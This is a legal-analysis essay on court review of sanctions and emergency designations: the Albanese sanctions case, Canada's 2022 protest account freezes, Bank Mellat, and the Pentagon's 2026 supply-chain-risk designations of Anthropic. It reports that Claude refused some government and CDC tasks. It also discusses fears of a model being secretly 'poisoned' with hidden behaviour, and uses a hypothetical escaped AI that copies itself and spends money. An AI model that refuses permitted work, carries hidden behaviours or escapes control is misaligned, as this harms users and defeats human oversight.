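Francesca Albanese is an Italian lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur, or independent expert, on the Palestinian territories. The State Department designated her for sanctions after she urged the ICC to prosecute Israelis and Americans. Her husband, Massimiliano Cali, and their daughter, a US citizen identified in court papers as L.C., sued in Washington on February 25, 2026. The Online Citizen's *US judge blocks Trump sanctions on UN Palestine expert Francesca Albanese* (2026) lists their claims under IEEPA, the Administrative Procedure Act, and the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. The family sought interim relief only on the First Amendment and IEEPA claims.

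Judge Richard Leon granted it on May 13 on the First Amendment claim and did not rule on the IEEPA claim. He had to decide whether Albanese, an Italian who lives abroad, has free-speech rights against the American government. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overrides US sanctions on UN official* reports that he concluded she does because she had lived and worked in the United States for several years, her daughter was born there, she owned a home in Washington, and she often returned for work. "Albanese has done nothing more than speak!" he wrote, pointing out that her recommendations did not bind the ICC.

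Reason's *Judge Stops U.S. Treasury From Sanctioning Someone's Speech* (2026) explains that Leon used Secretary of State Marco Rubio's announcement as evidence. Rubio had accused Albanese of antisemitism, support for terrorism and "open contempt for the United States, Israel, and the West". Because he had given his reasons publicly, the family didn't need internal emails to show why he had designated her. Officials who froze the hosting company's accounts would probably not announce that they disliked its owner's opinions.

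The government removed Albanese from the sanctions list. According to a note on a sanctions-law website that carries the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the ruling was apparently the first to block or set aside an OFAC listing on the merits of such a substantive claim. The advocates in Maine sent the opinion to their own judge on May 20 (ACLU, *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority*, 2026). Two days later, the D.C. Circuit suspended most of Leon's order in *Cali v. Trump* (2026), and on May 27 Albanese was back on the list.

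In June the D.C. Circuit (2026) extended the suspension until it decides the government's appeal, letting officials enforce the designation as long as they respected licenses that OFAC had issued to Cali and L.C. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote separately that the First Amendment does not cover what foreigners say abroad. Judge Karen Henderson joined him, so two of the panel's three judges held that view, according to *DC Circuit Allows Sanctions Against Anti-Israel UN Official To Go Into Effect* by the ACLJ, a conservative legal group that had filed a brief supporting the government.

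### Whether nationality explains the results

| Challengers | Sued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Radhakrishnan | April 2025 | Preliminary injunction for the two advocates, July 2025 |
| Rona and Davis | April 2025 | Permanent injunction for the two professors, July 2025 |
| Albanese's husband and daughter | February 2026 | Injunction in May 2026, suspended during the appeal |
| DAWN and the Taxpayers Alliance | July 2026 | Preliminary injunction in October 2026, expanded and made permanent in November |
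| Center for Constitutional Rights and three others | August 2026 | Request for preliminary injunction filed September 2026 |

Americans who wanted to speak have done better in court than the foreign target, and Katsas's opinion gives a legal reason for the difference. But the comparison rests on one foreigner, whose appeal is not over, and on decisions by a few trial judges. Furman decided two of the three cases in which Americans have won protection from the 2025 order.

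The Americans also asked for much less than Albanese's family did. They wanted protection from future penalties, while the family wanted the government to lift her designation. The order allows only foreigners to be designated, so no American could bring a case like hers under it. The charity cases suggest that nationality is only part of the explanation. KindHearts was an American organization and proved constitutional violations, yet the judge left its money frozen. The hosting company would have the constitutional rights that Katsas denied to Albanese, but would be asking for the kind of relief that courts have been slow to give anyone.

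### The finding that no judge examined

None of these rulings tested Trump's finding that the ICC is an unusual and extraordinary threat. Torresen assumed that the government's interest was important. Furman agreed that protecting foreign policy is very important and ruled only that the order restricted too much speech. Leon decided the family's case without reaching their IEEPA claims, and Katsas relied mainly on Albanese's lack of First Amendment rights.

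The government's first argument for the finding, stressed in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), is that the United States never joined the court or accepted its jurisdiction over American personnel. Member countries accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes committed on their territory, so an American soldier serving in one could still face prosecution. Congress warned in a 2002 law, which Trump quotes in the order, that the court might prosecute presidents and other senior officials as well as soldiers. The government also argues that a case against Israeli leaders sets a precedent for cases against Americans and interferes with American policy toward an ally.

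The ICC replied that Trump was trying to harm its "independent and impartial judicial work" (Global Issues, *International Criminal Court condemns US sanctions move*, 2025). In the ACLU's *Smith v. Trump*, lawyers for the Maine advocates object that the government claims a power to punish people for communicating information, and that Congress never authorized such restrictions. In *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, Davis (2026) also criticizes the sanctions on the judges, which she considers a threat to constitutional rights inside the United States. As a successful plaintiff, she is not neutral, but Furman's ruling supports her concern about speech.

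The evidence of a threat is stronger for Israel than for the United States. The ICC has outstanding warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, but it has closed its investigation of American soldiers in Afghanistan, according to the Jerusalem Post. The government can still argue that a future prosecutor might reopen it. Even after confirming these facts, a judge would have to decide whether a foreign court's legal work amounts to a "threat", the kind of judgment Garrity refused to make about Nicaragua.

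## Canada's account freezes of 2022 and Britain's Bank Mellat case

No judge in the ICC cases tested the president's finding of a threat, and American courts have mostly refused to review emergency declarations. Canadian courts have been much more willing. In February 2022 the Canadian government declared an emergency over protests against COVID-19 rules and made banks freeze protesters' accounts. Two courts later compared the government's stated reasons with its evidence and found the declaration unlawful, but the first ruling came almost two years after the freeze ended. In Britain, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of the country's financial system waited even longer to win its case.

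### How protesters' names reached the banks

The Freedom Convoy protest began over a rule requiring truck drivers entering Canada to be vaccinated. Hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa on January 28, 2022, and protesters blocked the streets around Parliament for about three weeks. Others blockaded border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge between Windsor and Detroit, which carries 30% of Canada's road trade with the United States. At the Coutts crossing in Alberta, police seized 14 guns on the morning of February 14 and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder. The same day, the government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since Parliament passed it in 1988.

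The next day it issued the Emergency Economic Measures Order. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the order required banks, credit unions, insurers and crowdfunding platforms to freeze the property of every "designated person" without a court order. The government published no list of designated persons. The term covered anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in a prohibited assembly, and anyone who gave or collected money for one. Each institution had to work out whether it held such a person's property and report what it found to the police or the intelligence service.

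Between February 15 and 23, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) gave financial institutions information about some 57 people and entities, drawn from its own investigations and those of the Ottawa and Ontario police. The institutions froze about 257 accounts, which by official estimates held roughly C$8 million. The RCMP superintendent in charge later admitted under cross-examination that his force had needed only a "bare belief" that someone met the definition. Account holders had no procedure for disputing that belief.

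By February 22, the RCMP was telling banks that it no longer believed the people it had named were breaking the rules. The government revoked the emergency on February 23, nine days after declaring it, so the order froze accounts for about eight days at most.

Challengers had gone to court quickly. Kristen Nagle, a nurse who had joined the protest, filed the first case on February 17, and three more followed within a week. But by the time Nagle's motion to suspend the measures came before a judge on February 25, they had already ended.

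### A statute written to allow review

The Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act, under which a cabinet proclamation was "conclusive evidence" that a war, invasion or insurrection existed. Pierre Trudeau's government used the older law in 1970 after separatists kidnapped two officials in Quebec, and judges could not question whether the conditions for using it existed.

In 1988 Canada's Parliament wanted the Emergencies Act to set conditions that a court could check. The first draft let the cabinet declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. A committee changed this to require a belief "on reasonable grounds". The minister responsible, Perrin Beatty, said the change would let people who thought a declaration frivolous take the government to court. The US Congress had done roughly the opposite in 1976, when it removed the definition of "national emergency" from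 its own bill.

The cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe two things before it declares a public order emergency:

- **There is a threat to the security of Canada.** The act borrows its definition from the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The relevant part covers activities that aim at or support serious violence, or the threat of it, against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose.
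- **The threat is serious enough to be a national emergency.** This means an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. It must also either seriously endanger people's lives, health or safety and exceed a province's capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

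The government must consult the provinces before acting. Within seven sitting days of the declaration, it must also give both houses of Parliament a written explanation, which lawyers call the Section 58 Explanation. A parliamentary committee then reviews the use of the powers, and a public inquiry examines the whole episode. The government tabled its explanation on February 16, two days after the declaration. Anyone who wanted to challenge the finding could therefore compare the government's official reasons with the evidence.

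### The 2024 ruling

The government argued that the cases had become moot once it revoked the emergency, so Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court first had to decide whether to hear them. He went ahead partly because, without a ruling, a government could take the same measures again. Two of the challengers, Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, could sue on their own behalf because banks had frozen their accounts. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Canadian Constitution Foundation sued in the public interest.

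Mosley applied reasonableness review, the usual Canadian test for official decisions. Under this test, a decision must follow from coherent reasoning, and the facts and the law must justify it. The test resembles arbitrary-and-capricious review in the United States, except that it covers cabinet decisions, while the American test does not cover the president's. According to the law firm Torys' *Federal Court finds Emergencies Act orders exceed government’s powers* (2024), Mosley also held that the inquiry and the act's other accountability mechanisms were not a substitute for judicial review.

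Mosley ruled in January 2024 that there had been no national emergency. The proclamation declared an emergency "throughout Canada", which he called an overstatement. Police had cleared the Ambassador Bridge the day before the declaration, and most provincial premiers had told the prime minister that they did not need the Emergencies Act. The situation had exceeded the authorities' capacity only in Ottawa, and Mosley thought a failure of police leadership might partly explain that.

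Mosley also found no qualifying threat to security. The economic harm was real but was not serious violence. The weapons at Coutts were the only clear example of a threat of such violence, and the RCMP had dealt with them under ordinary criminal law. He added that the government's reasons would have been enough if Parliament had left "threats to the security of Canada" undefined.

Near the end of his ruling, Mosley admitted that he had started out leaning toward the government and might have agreed to invoke the act if he had been at the cabinet table. He acknowledged that he had hindsight and a fuller record than ministers did.

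### Discretion to act and conditions for acting

The government appealed, arguing that Mosley had replaced the cabinet's judgment with his own. On January 16, 2026, three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling. They reviewed the cabinet's decision for themselves and did not defend his remark about hindsight. The legal newsletter *Emergency! The Federal Court of Appeal and the Emergencies Act Decision* (2026) points out that their own review made the remark largely irrelevant.

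The government argued that the judges should defer to the cabinet on the whole decision because the cabinet is at the top of the executive and had to act quickly on uncertain information. The judges accepted this only for the choice of whether to declare an emergency once the statutory conditions exist. The cabinet has wide discretion over that choice because it must weigh competing interests in a fast-moving situation. But whether it has reasonable grounds to believe that the conditions exist is an objective legal question, and the cabinet cannot lower the threshold by reading the statute loosely.

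Judges Garrity and McFadden thought that reviewing an emergency would draw them into policy, which is one of the main American arguments for refusing review. The Canadian judges avoided this problem by leaving the policy choice to ministers and reviewing whether the conditions Parliament had set for making it were met. Their task was easier than the American judges', however, because the Canadian act defines its terms.

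Much of the appeal concerned the phrase "serious violence". The government said the phrase excluded only minor acts, such as throwing tomatoes at politicians. The court held that violence against people had to involve at least bodily harm. The government also argued that blocking critical infrastructure could be as dangerous as damaging it, and so amounted to serious violence against property. The judges rejected this too, noting that such a reading would let the government declare an emergency over any protest that blocked a railway or pipeline.

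### Checking the explanation against the evidence

The judges compared the Section 58 Explanation with what ministers knew at the time. They found "very little hard evidence" of serious violence, or threats of it, outside Coutts. Much of the document concerned trade or described what might happen. Officials wrote that the convoy "could" increase support for violent extremism. They also mentioned bomb threats against Vancouver hospitals and suspicious packages sent to members of Parliament, but conceded that nobody had yet linked either to the convoy.

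The internal evidence was worse for the government. CSIS had assessed that the protests did not pose a threat to the security of Canada as defined in its own statute. The assessment did not bind the cabinet, which had other sources, and the CSIS director personally agreed with the decision to use the act. But the judges thought it should have carried substantial weight because CSIS specializes in such threats. The clerk of the Privy Council, the country's top civil servant, asked for an alternative assessment on February 14, but the government declared the emergency before anyone had written one.

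The clerk had also sent the prime minister a memorandum recommending that he invoke the act. Officials promised in the memorandum to provide a more detailed threat assessment "under separate cover", but the clerk later testified that no such written assessment existed. The officials reported no current evidence of significant involvement by extremist groups, but still concluded that the situation met the definition of a threat. They warned that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge".

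The power to declare an emergency formally belongs to the Governor in Council, meaning the governor general acting on the cabinet's advice. Government lawyers argued that the challengers could not use this memorandum because only papers put before the Governor in Council, not those put before the cabinet, counted as evidence. The court rejected the distinction and let the challengers use the memorandum because the cabinet makes the decision in practice.

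The court also found no reasonable basis for declaring a national emergency. It agreed with the government that ministers need not examine every statute before acting. But police already had powers under the Criminal Code to arrest people for assault, carrying weapons to a public meeting and causing a disturbance, and they had cleared most of the blockades without emergency powers. The judges refused to let government lawyers argue for the first time in court that soldiers lacked the training or equipment to help the police. If that was a reason for invoking the act, the cabinet should have had evidence of it when it decided. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) suggests that ministers may therefore sometimes have to seek more information before they act. The legal blog's author had assisted lawyers for the Canadian Constitution Foundation, but the passages he quotes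 support his reading.

The government did face a serious problem. According to the Attorney General of Canada's *Applicant's Memorandum of Argument* (2026), tow-truck drivers refused to help, court injunctions had not worked, and Alberta and Manitoba had both asked for federal assistance. These facts support the claim that authorities were struggling to restore order, but they are much weaker evidence of a threat of serious violence.

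This kind of review would help the hosting company from the earlier example. Suppose officials justified the freeze by writing that its software "could" copy itself to other machines, while the government's own technical agency had found no sign of an escape. A Canadian judge would give the agency's assessment considerable weight. If officials had never asked the company to switch the system off, the judge might count that against them too.

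But the judges agreed with the government that the question was whether the cabinet "acted reasonably in finding reasonable grounds", not whether there was actually a threat. If officials froze the company's accounts because of a detailed and credible report that later turned out to be wrong, the finding could be lawful even though it was false.

### Search and seizure

The challengers also won under section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects against unreasonable search or seizure. Mosley held that the Charter applied to what the banks did under the order because the government had in effect enlisted them. He reasoned that account holders who suddenly could not reach their money would regard that as a seizure, and that making banks tell the police about customers' finances was a search. He found the order unreasonable because it did not require objective grounds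 for suspecting anyone. The government could not justify it as a necessary limit on the right because less intrusive measures were available.

The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the finding of a breach. Its summary, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), emphasizes the searches. Banks had to disclose, without a warrant or specific procedures, property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person. The court called the process "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". The Attorney General of Canada argues that the information sharing was reasonable and that judges should not apply criminal-law standards to it.

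Mosley's view that a freeze is a seizure matches Judge Carr's in the KindHearts case. Neither judge required a hearing before the government could act. Some challengers argued that another Canadian law, the Bill of Rights, entitled account holders to a hearing first, but Mosley thought requiring one would defeat the purpose of emergency powers. A government that froze accounts over an escaped AI could probably rely on the same reasoning, at least for the first few days.

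### The inquiry that reached the opposite conclusion

In February 2023, eleven months before Mosley's ruling, the public inquiry required by the act concluded that the cabinet had met the legal threshold. Its commissioner, Justice Paul Rouleau, had heard from the prime minister, eight other ministers and many other witnesses. He nevertheless criticized the freeze for giving people no clear way to get their accounts released.

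Rouleau and the courts disagreed mostly about how much freedom the statute gave ministers, and less about the events themselves. Rouleau thought that words like "threat" and "serious" were open-ended and left "scope for reasonable people to disagree". The Federal Court of Appeal replied that a broad term does not make an objective test discretionary, and that Parliament had narrowed the term at issue by defining it. It also noted that Rouleau's job was to examine the circumstances, while the courts had to decide whether the declaration was lawful. Rouleau had accepted that his findings did not bind the courts.

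An experienced judge examined the same events and found the threshold met, which is a good reason not to treat the emergency as an obvious fabrication. The inquiry still helped the challengers, because the courts admitted testimony and documents it had uncovered. These included the CSIS assessment and evidence that the RCMP commissioner thought police had not yet used all their existing tools. Without an inquiry, the owners of a frozen account might never learn that such documents existed.

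### The appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada

The government asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case in March 2026, and the court agreed on October 22. The court gave no reasons, as is usual, and will also hear cross-appeals by the two civil liberties groups, according to Bronskill's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies* (2026). The docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (Supreme Court of Canada, 2026), lists deadlines for written arguments through May 10, 2027, but no hearing date yet. A decision will therefore come more than five years after the freeze.

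The government's main complaint, quoted in The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), is that the courts engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". It says the courts decided for themselves whether an emergency existed, when they should have asked whether officials acted reasonably on the information they had. This could make future governments too slow to respond to a crisis. The civil liberties association answered that the government was merely repeating arguments it had already lost.

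Mosley's admission gives the complaint some support, but the complaint is less persuasive against the appeal ruling. The CSIS assessment and the clerk's warning both predated the declaration, so judges could consider them without hindsight. The Supreme Court could still adopt a more deferential reading of "reasonable grounds", which would make the case much less useful to future challengers.

There is also reason for caution regardless of the appeal. As Administrative Law Matters notes, the emergency had long passed by the time the judges ruled. Nobody had to worry that a decision against the government would put trucks back on the Ambassador Bridge. A judge deciding during the protest, or while the government insisted that an AI was still loose, might have been much more deferential.

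### Bank Mellat and the British Treasury

Britain's Supreme Court has also closely examined the reasons for a financial restriction. In October 2009 the Treasury used the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 to order all British financial firms to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank. The Treasury said the bank had provided services to companies involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programs. The order shut the bank out of one of the world's main financial centers, though it did not freeze the bank's assets.

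The bank lost in the High Court in 2010 and in the Court of Appeal in 2011. In June 2013 the Supreme Court quashed the order in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*. It held by 5–4 that singling out this bank was irrational and disproportionate. Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, accepted that nuclear proliferation was a grave threat and that ministers deserved considerable latitude in responding. But he found that other Iranian banks handling international trade posed the same risk of being used by nuclear buyers, and that the Treasury had not adequately explained why it left others alone. The court also held by 6–3 that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond before imposing the order.

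The bank thus won without showing that the nuclear threat was false. The hosting company could make a similar argument if officials froze its accounts but left alone a dozen other companies that ran the same software. The ruling on notice would help it less, because a government can usually justify acting without warning when money could disappear within minutes.

The Treasury relied partly on secret evidence. British courts hear such evidence in a closed material procedure, in which the judge excludes the affected party and its lawyers from part of the case. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents that party's interests in the closed hearing. The advocate can argue that the government should disclose more and challenge the secret evidence. But after reading it, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the excluded party without permission.

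Special advocates depend on what the client can tell them before they see the secret evidence. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that the Treasury had to tell Bank Mellat enough about the allegations for the bank to give its advocates useful instructions. American law gives the owners of frozen property no equivalent advocate, although Judge Carr suggested something similar for KindHearts.

At the government's request, the Supreme Court held a closed hearing of its own, the first in its history, which turned out to be unnecessary. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, reported that nothing in the secret judgment the justices had read could have affected their reasoning, and he urged judges to be wary of such requests. The government may have honestly believed that the material mattered, but the justices had to read it to find out whether it did.

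The order had expired in October 2010, so quashing it did not restore the business the bank had lost. European Union sanctions had also covered the bank since July 2010, which made it harder to tell how much of the later damage the British order had caused. The bank sued the Treasury for damages under the Human Rights Act, eventually claiming more than £1 billion. The government settled in June 2019, as the trial was due to start, without disclosing the terms. Almost ten years had passed since the order. Unlike a large bank, the hosting company probably could not afford to litigate for that long, even if it had an equally good case.

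## The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, a supply-chain risk. It acted under procurement law and did not freeze any of the company's money. The dispute matters here because two courts reviewed official findings that the company's AI endangered national security. A trial judge in San Francisco found that officials had used the finding to punish a critic, but an appeals court in Washington found that they had good grounds for it.

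### A dispute over two uses of Claude

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, according to Judge Rita Lin's August 27 ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The terms did not concern the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

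In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He made his case in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and in a public essay and a newspaper interview.

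On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

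The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a social media post that called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and told the Pentagon to designate it. He announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, though the Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months. He signed the formal determinations on March 3.

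### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Both required him to state in writing that national security required the measure and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The laws differ in ways that affected the lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
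| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Other safeguards | Consultation with officials and an explanation to Congress; regulations add an intelligence risk assessment | A chance to respond, which may also come later in urgent cases |
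| Route to court | Ordinary lawsuit in a federal trial court | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days; no other court may review the action |

The government had an easier case under section 4713. A company that openly limits what its product will do is hard to describe as an adversary planning sabotage, but the government can more plausibly argue that the company "manipulates" how the product works.

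Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9. Like Xiaomi, it could still use its own money to pay lawyers.

### What Judge Lin found

Lin blocked both officials' orders and the section 3252 designation on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. The government then removed the labels, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

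The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work. They said that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon installs it. They also said that an update requires replacing the whole model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new one before anyone uses it.

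The government offered no evidence against this and changed its argument. On March 17 Michael had sworn that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, so their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic itself.

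Lin then looked at the reasons for the distrust. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms and because it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin saw the reference to the press as direct evidence that officials were punishing speech. The First Amendment then required the government to show that it would have taken the same measures without the speech, and it failed to.

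Officials' conduct also undermined their explanation. On March 4, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". A signed contract would not stop a supplier that secretly wanted to sabotage its product. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. The Pentagon's continued use of Claude is weaker evidence, since replacing software takes time.

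Applying the Supreme Court's census ruling, Lin concluded that the stated reason appeared to be a pretext. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided it instead. He said his office had taken over assessments involving AI after a reorganization, but the Pentagon had not amended the regulations. The record also contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

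Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation set aside, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She cited *Dalton v. Specter* in rejecting a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. She could still stop agencies from carrying out his order because it violated the First Amendment. An owner of frozen assets who has a constitutional claim might likewise be able to stop agencies from carrying out a freeze that the president ordered personally.

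Her ruling on notice would help the hosting company less. She held that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before the designation, because it had shown no urgency. Her example of urgency was a freeze on a suspected terrorist group's assets.

### What the D.C. Circuit found

The appeals court had already refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. MeriTalk reports that the two courts' early orders left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

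Government lawyers also argued that the statute gave the court no power to suspend a designation. The judges did not decide that question, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The same argument could come up under an AI freeze power if the legislature sent cases to a special court without mentioning interim relief.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the statute. He reasoned that Anthropic trains limits into Claude and that those limits had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon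 unsure that the model would perform as needed. Katsas did not need to rely on the theory that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely.

Katsas rejected the constitutional claims too. He held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the decision. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

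Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that her dissent rested on the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Its summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, apparently a slip for "did not", since the majority had upheld the designation on the ground that Anthropic did. Henderson does not always oppose the administration, and a few months earlier she had joined Katsas's opinion denying free-speech rights to Francesca Albanese, the UN expert under sanctions.

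### How similar evidence led to opposite results

Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an order to private companies that the government's lawyers conceded Hegseth had no power to issue. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from Pentagon systems and contracts, under a statute with a broader definition. Each court could therefore have been right about its own statute.

The two courts' conclusions about motive are harder to reconcile, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the reasons the appeals court described also came largely from an under secretary's memo.

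The timing gives Katsas's view some support. On February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused the term, Hegseth threatened to make the designation if Anthropic refused it. This suggests the contract mattered. But Amodei had been publicly criticizing the Pentagon's position since January, and Michael's memo listed the company's behavior in the press as a reason for the finding. Officials may well have cared about both, in which case the outcome depends on how much each court requires the government to prove about what it would have done anyway.

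The courts also disagreed about what Claude's refusals showed. Lin described a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for national security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Lin saw no sign of malice or even negligence. Katsas treated refusals of government tasks as evidence that the model might fail when the military needed it.

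According to Michael, the dispute over the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude. Anthropic took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. Lin gave the episode little weight, but the D.C. Circuit treated the resulting uncertainty as part of the risk.

The government can make its best case without claiming that Anthropic would commit sabotage. A commander needs software that works the first time, and a supplier that trains its own values into a model may not be able to predict every request the model will refuse. Canceling one contract might not remove Claude from products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government,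 accepts that courts may review national security claims. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but weaker ones for declaring a supply-chain risk, because both statutes also require the government to consider less intrusive measures. If the danger lies in values trained into Claude, it already existed while the Pentagon was praising the model, and signing the new contract would not have removed it.

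### The rehearing request

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. According to its earlier brief, Anthropic (2026), the company did not receive a determination dated March 3 until March 19.

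The court's recent case law gives the notice argument some support. In August it held that the Pentagon should have let the Chinese sensor maker Hesai see and answer the unclassified evidence before listing it as a Chinese military company. But section 4713 expressly allows delayed notice in urgent cases, so the government can distinguish that ruling. Hesai's victory was also limited, because the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon and left the listing in place.

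Outside critics have focused on the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the statute's legislative history points to a different kind of threat. The industry group CCIA, which joined a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

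Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a prediction. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20. The government has also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of August, that appeal was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

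### Why claims about an opaque AI are hard to disprove

The behavior of a model like Claude comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted in training, not from a list of rules that an inspector could read. Developers mostly learn what it will do by giving it tasks and watching the results, and even a long series of tests covers only a small share of the situations it might meet. An official can therefore sincerely fear that a model will fail in combat, or that someone has hidden a harmful behavior in it, even with no evidence that anyone has. At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted.

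Officials could make the same claim about any advanced model. If a company's tests find nothing, officials can answer that the hidden flaw appears only under conditions nobody tried, and the company cannot prove that no such flaw exists. An official who wants to punish a company can therefore rely on a general truth about AI, and a judge who asks only whether a risk exists will have to agree.

Lin dealt with this by separating the claims that evidence could settle from those it could not. Whether Anthropic can reach an installed model depends on network access, and no one disputed that it cannot. The claim that Anthropic might tamper with a future model was a prediction. The government had no good answers when Lin asked what made Anthropic more dangerous than other suppliers, why the Pentagon's testing would miss such tampering, and what its audit of the existing software had found.

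The judge in Anthropic's case could be demanding because the Pentagon decided when to install a new model, so waiting carried little risk. A judge hearing the hosting company's case would have less room to be demanding, since the government would say that the AI was already loose and spending money.

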